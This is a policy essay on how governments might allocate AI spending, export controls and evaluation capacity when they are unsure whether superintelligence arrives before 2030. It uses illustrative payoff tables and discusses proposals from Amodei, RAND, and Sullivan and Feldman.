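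In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to Zvi, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi also quotes the AI Futures Project calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The forecasters with the shortest timelines are therefore among those who most want to slow down.

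Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for customers and investors is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning. The leading company would benefit from rules that preserve its lead. This is a good reason for a government to set the limits, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself.

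Governments were less keen. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused to slow down and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. A two-sided agreement may still be possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game and finds that the players may have reason to cooperate once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment.

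*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* is more favourable to racing. It compares cooperation, a bid for national advantage and a global moratorium. Cooperation does best when timelines are long and alignment is easy, while a bid for advantage becomes more viable when timelines are short, particularly if other countries seem unlikely to cooperate. Because the ranking also depends on how hard alignment is, two governments that expect the same arrival date could reasonably choose different strategies.

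### A worked example

Suppose a government can choose one of three programmes, and "soon" means before 2030. The payoffs are illustrative and represent everything the government cares about, including security and prosperity.

| Programme | Superintelligence comes soon | It does not come soon |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | 100 | 20 |
| Adoption-first | 30 | 70 |
| Mixed | 80 | 60 |

Let p be the probability of "soon". The expected payoffs are then:

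- Frontier-first: 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p
- Adoption-first: 30p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 40p
- Mixed: 80p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 20p

The mixed programme beats both frontier-first and adoption-first whenever p is between 0.17 and 0.67, so an official choosing among the three would set the same budget whether the true chance is 35% or 50%. That difference would matter only if the mixed programme were not an option, because frontier-first beats adoption-first when p is above 0.42.

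Small errors in p also matter little near the edges of that range. If p is 0.15, the middle of Ege Erdil's estimate for an intelligence explosion within three years, adoption-first scores 64 and the mixed programme scores 63. An official who won't name a probability could instead compare how far each choice might fall short of the best one. The largest shortfall is 50 points for frontier-first, 70 for adoption-first and 20 for the mixed programme.

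However, the mixed programme does well because of the payoffs, and other reasonable payoffs give other answers.

| Change to the example | Adoption-first is best | Mixed is best | Frontier-first is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| Running two programmes wastes 10 points in both cases | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| If superintelligence comes soon, racing costs 40 points, and the mixed programme half that | below 0.25 | above 0.25 | never |
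| Being first is decisive, so frontier-first pays 300 if superintelligence comes soon | below 0.16 | never | above 0.16 |
| Companies would build it anyway, so adoption-first pays 80 and mixed pays 95 if it comes soon | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.89 | above 0.89 |

If p is 0.3 throughout, the mixed programme wins in two rows, adoption-first in two and frontier-first in one. Two people who agree completely about the date can therefore disagree about funding: someone who believes in a decisive lead can favour racing at odds of one in six, while someone who fears the race itself may never favour it.

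The last row seems closest to the American situation, because private companies already pay for nearly all frontier work. The federal government could still influence that work at little cost through permits, immigration and security, but spending a few billion dollars more on building larger models would probably change the arrival date very little. The same sum would achieve much more if spent on testing or on training civil servants.

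Slowing down doesn't fit into the table because it changes p, the chance of superintelligence before 2030. If a slowdown cut p from 0.7 to 0.4, the best programme under the original payoffs would switch from frontier-first to mixed.

### What better information is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the original example with p at 0.4, the mixed programme scores 68. A government that could learn the answer before spending anything would choose frontier-first if superintelligence were coming soon and adoption-first if it weren't. Its expected score would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70, or 82. Perfect information is therefore worth 14 points, more than a fifth of the mixed programme's score.

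Real evidence is worth less because it is uncertain and comes late. Suppose the government starts with the mixed programme and learns that superintelligence is near too late to gain from switching to frontier-first. If it learns instead that superintelligence is not near, it can still switch to adoption-first and get the full value. The expected payoff is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70, or 74, so even late information is worth 6 points.

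A government could fund more evidence like METR's report on Anthropic, which cost little compared with a data centre and led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher by years. The Atlantic Council's Commission on AI proposes a national scorecard that would track indicators of innovation, talent, energy and other areas. The scorecard would be more useful if officials decided in advance which results would lead them to shift funding. Otherwise, everyone can easily read it as support for the existing budget.

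The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also asked for the option to slow down, since the tools for doing so are useful even if nobody uses them for years. A government has that option only if the tools, such as a way to verify a slowdown, exist before it wants to use them.

### How long each investment takes

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Some public investments take effect much faster than this comparison suggests, but others are too slow to help if superintelligence arrives soon.

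The table gives rough lead times for projects that begin now.

| Investment | When it delivers | If superintelligence comes before 2030 | If it comes much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Months through existing groups, about 18 months through new public bodies | Can warn officials while they still have choices | Shows which models are safe and good enough to use |
| Staff training | Months | Helps agencies use stronger models and notice errors | Useful, but staff need it again as models change |
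| Procurement reform | Months for new rules, years to replace old systems | Only the quick parts help | Useful for many years |
| Chip factories | Four to five years | Mostly too late | Useful to most industries |
| Grid connections for new power plants | About five years | Mostly too late | Useful to everyone who buys electricity |

Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and by November he reported that they had started. METR had been examining the company's data since August, so the whole process took longer than two months. Public bodies take longer still. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes about 18 months of progress after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, during which governments set up AI safety institutes and linked them with leading laboratories to test advanced models.

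Purchasing can also be quick if the product exists. In 2025, the first $1 AI subscriptions came four months after the White House issued new guidance on buying AI. But approval for national security work can take over a year, and an agency may need several more years to replace the systems that hold its records. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona factory in late 2024, more than four years after announcing it in May 2020.

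Because of these delays, chip factories and power plants started in 2027 would open in about 2032, so they suit a government that expects superintelligence in the 2030s or later. Although such projects are commonly assumed to be preparations for an AGI race, they would open too late for a government that expects superintelligence in 2028. That government should mostly pay for evaluators, better security and emergency plans, and try to finish the factories it has already begun.

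If the chance of superintelligence arriving is h each year, a project that takes L years has a (1 − h)^L chance of being ready first. With h at 15%, a six-month training scheme has a 92% chance and a five-year power plant has a 44% chance. With h at 5%, the power plant's chance rises to 77%. The plant would still produce valuable electricity if superintelligence arrived first, but a test meant to catch a dangerous model would be useless if it came too late. Governments should therefore fund evaluation early, even if officials think superintelligence is probably far off.

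Some government capacity helps with adoption and would also be useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that new discoveries made with AI will spread quickly to rivals, so Washington has little time to benefit from each one. It calls for a "conversion machine", institutions that can assess a breakthrough and turn it into a working defence before rivals do. An office that can quickly fix flaws that AI finds in federal software would be worthwhile whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2040.

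### Export controls over a few years and over many

The case for restricting China's access to chips depends heavily on timing. Amodei made it most clearly in a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). He thinks China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI will probably fall within those years. If so, the controls only have to work until then. His plan to slow AI development also relies on them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment so that China can't overtake American companies while they take more care.

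Over the longer term, controls also give China a reason to replace American chips. Suppose, for illustration, that without controls China would import 80 units of chips a year and make 20, with its own production growing 20% a year. With controls, it imports none, but its companies invest more and production grows 60% a year.

| Year | Chips without controls | Chips with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
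| 3 | 109 | 51 |
| 5 | 121 | 131 |
| 7 | 140 | 336 |

With controls, China gets fewer chips than it would without them in each of the first four years, and more from the fifth. Its cumulative total catches up during the seventh. On these numbers, controls help the United States a great deal if superintelligence comes in year three and harm it if superintelligence comes in year ten. If China's production under the controls grew only 25% a year, the controls would keep working for much longer. Nobody knows the true rate, but production can't keep growing at 60% a year without the machines that print advanced chips, which is a reason to pay particular attention to controls on those machines.

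The Cairo Review article describes other harms from the controls. American and allied chip companies lose Chinese customers and the research money those sales would have provided. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. The two governments also find it harder to cooperate on AI safety, which would matter most if superintelligence were near. The article's author has written with Graylin, so their similar views are not fully independent. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* calls the controls a tool of "diminishing effectiveness" and points to the small gap between the two countries' best models. But that gap is a poor test of the controls, because a chip shortage limits how many copies of a model a country can run more than whether it can train one.

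Lifting the chip controls today also wouldn't recover the losses they have already caused. The controls are four years old, and since Beijing now limits imports of Nvidia chips itself, lifting them would probably not persuade China to stop building a domestic supply. Keeping them preserves an option, because Washington can allow sales next year but can't take back chips it has let Nvidia sell. A later sale is worth less if Huawei has taken the customer by then, but that risk seems worth accepting for someone who gives superintelligence even a modest chance of arriving before 2030.

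### Plans that keep options open

RAND published a strategy for this kind of uncertainty on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first essay. It calls the strategy Freedom of Action, and its aim is to secure an advantage for the United States while making sure that humanity survives with some control over its future. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises seven strategies that RAND compares:

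- **Dominance:** the United States leads and suppresses rival programmes.
- **Co-development:** an American-led group that includes China builds safe superintelligence together.
- **Preparedness:** countries coordinate informally, test models and build the capacity to recover from accidents.
- **Moratorium:** a verified global halt above certain thresholds.
- **Deterrence:** the United States stops its own most advanced work and prevents, or if necessary destroys, programmes abroad.
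- **Continuity of society:** if everything else fails, protected settlements keep some people alive and free.
- **Acceleration:** markets and rapid development produce safety as a by-product.

The choice between them depends on five uncertainties: how close dangerous AI is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether anyone can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad. Only the first is mainly about time. RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) says each of the seven strategies relies on unsettled assumptions, and that committing too early or too late closes off options.

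RAND therefore wants money to go to things that several strategies need. These include safety research, the ability to see what domestic and foreign AI developers are doing, technology for verifying agreements, security agencies that can use AI, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Clark, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, concludes that this will be expensive. He compares the present American approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

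Keeping every option open is sensible but difficult. Dominance requires secrecy about American models, while co-development requires sharing them with China, and years spent on one will make the other less believable. The easiest options to maintain are those both strategies would use, such as trained inspectors and ways to check what a data centre is running. A government could keep those for decades, but it will eventually have to choose between dominance and co-development.

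Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who previously built AI systems in the US government, address that choice more directly in their Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, with a different policy for each.

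| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Consider a Manhattan-style project, the tightest export controls and talks on mutual restraint | Protect the lead, with more room to slow down alone |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Stay at the frontier and build defences as fast as the models improve | Use the short lead to strengthen defences, and invest in robotics |
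| Limited AI, hard to copy | Steady research, rapid adoption at home and in the armed forces | Focus on safety and shared prosperity |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | Spread American systems abroad, with few benefits from export controls | Let expected sales guide investment, and compete to supply other countries |

Superintelligence appears in four of the eight worlds, but Sullivan and Feldman raise the idea of a new Manhattan Project in only one of them. They want officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the most dangerous alternatives. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that a different world was becoming more likely. The scheme allows for worlds in which chip controls do little good, even though Sullivan shaped the original controls.

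The questions are not independent, however. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so the situation in the top right cell may not last long. The scheme also covers whether superintelligence will come, but not when. A new Manhattan Project in 2027 would have a very different budget depending on whether the goal was two years away or twenty. An official would need to add lead times to the scheme before using it to write a spending plan.

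### Too thin, or too relaxed about catastrophe

One objection to hedging is that a government with several goals may fail at all of them. In the worked example, splitting the money between the frontier-first and adoption-first programmes might score only their average, 65 if superintelligence comes soon and 45 if it doesn't, and so never beat both. The mixed programme scores 15 points more in each case because the example assumes that the first dollars in each area do the most good and that some spending helps with both aims.

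That assumption is reasonable for evaluators and training, since an agency's first 50 specialists probably achieve more than its next 50. It is wrong for a chip factory, because a half-built factory makes no chips. A good mixed programme would therefore fully fund a few cheap things and avoid half-sized versions of the expensive ones. The Atlantic Council's commission treats innovation and integration as equal priorities and says progress in any area depends on the weakest link in another. Both claims may be true, but they are little help to an official deciding what to cut.

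The opposite objection is that an average payoff hides the worst outcome. Suppose p is 0.8, so that frontier-first pays 84 in the original example and the mixed programme pays 76. If racing also adds a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points when superintelligence comes soon, the expected payoff of frontier-first falls by 8, to 76, and it no longer has an advantage. A loss of 1,000 is only ten times the size of the best payoff, which seems low for human extinction.

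The same arithmetic can justify racing if an official believes the catastrophe would be a Chinese government with sole control of superintelligence. A tiny change in either probability can outweigh everything else, and nobody can measure either one to within 1%. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons everyone shares, such as preventing suffering, and duties that come with a particular role. A president has a duty to protect Americans from China and also shares everyone's reason to avoid a disaster that kills people in both countries. Nagel thought reasoning could not remove this kind of conflict.

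A more practical approach is to set limits before comparing payoffs. A government could refuse to fund or speed up work on systems that improve themselves until independent evaluators had confirmed that people could still stop those systems. It could also require private companies, which do nearly all of this work, to wait for the same confirmation. The limit would apply whether officials expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2045, but if they expected it in 2027, they would have to hire the evaluators this winter.
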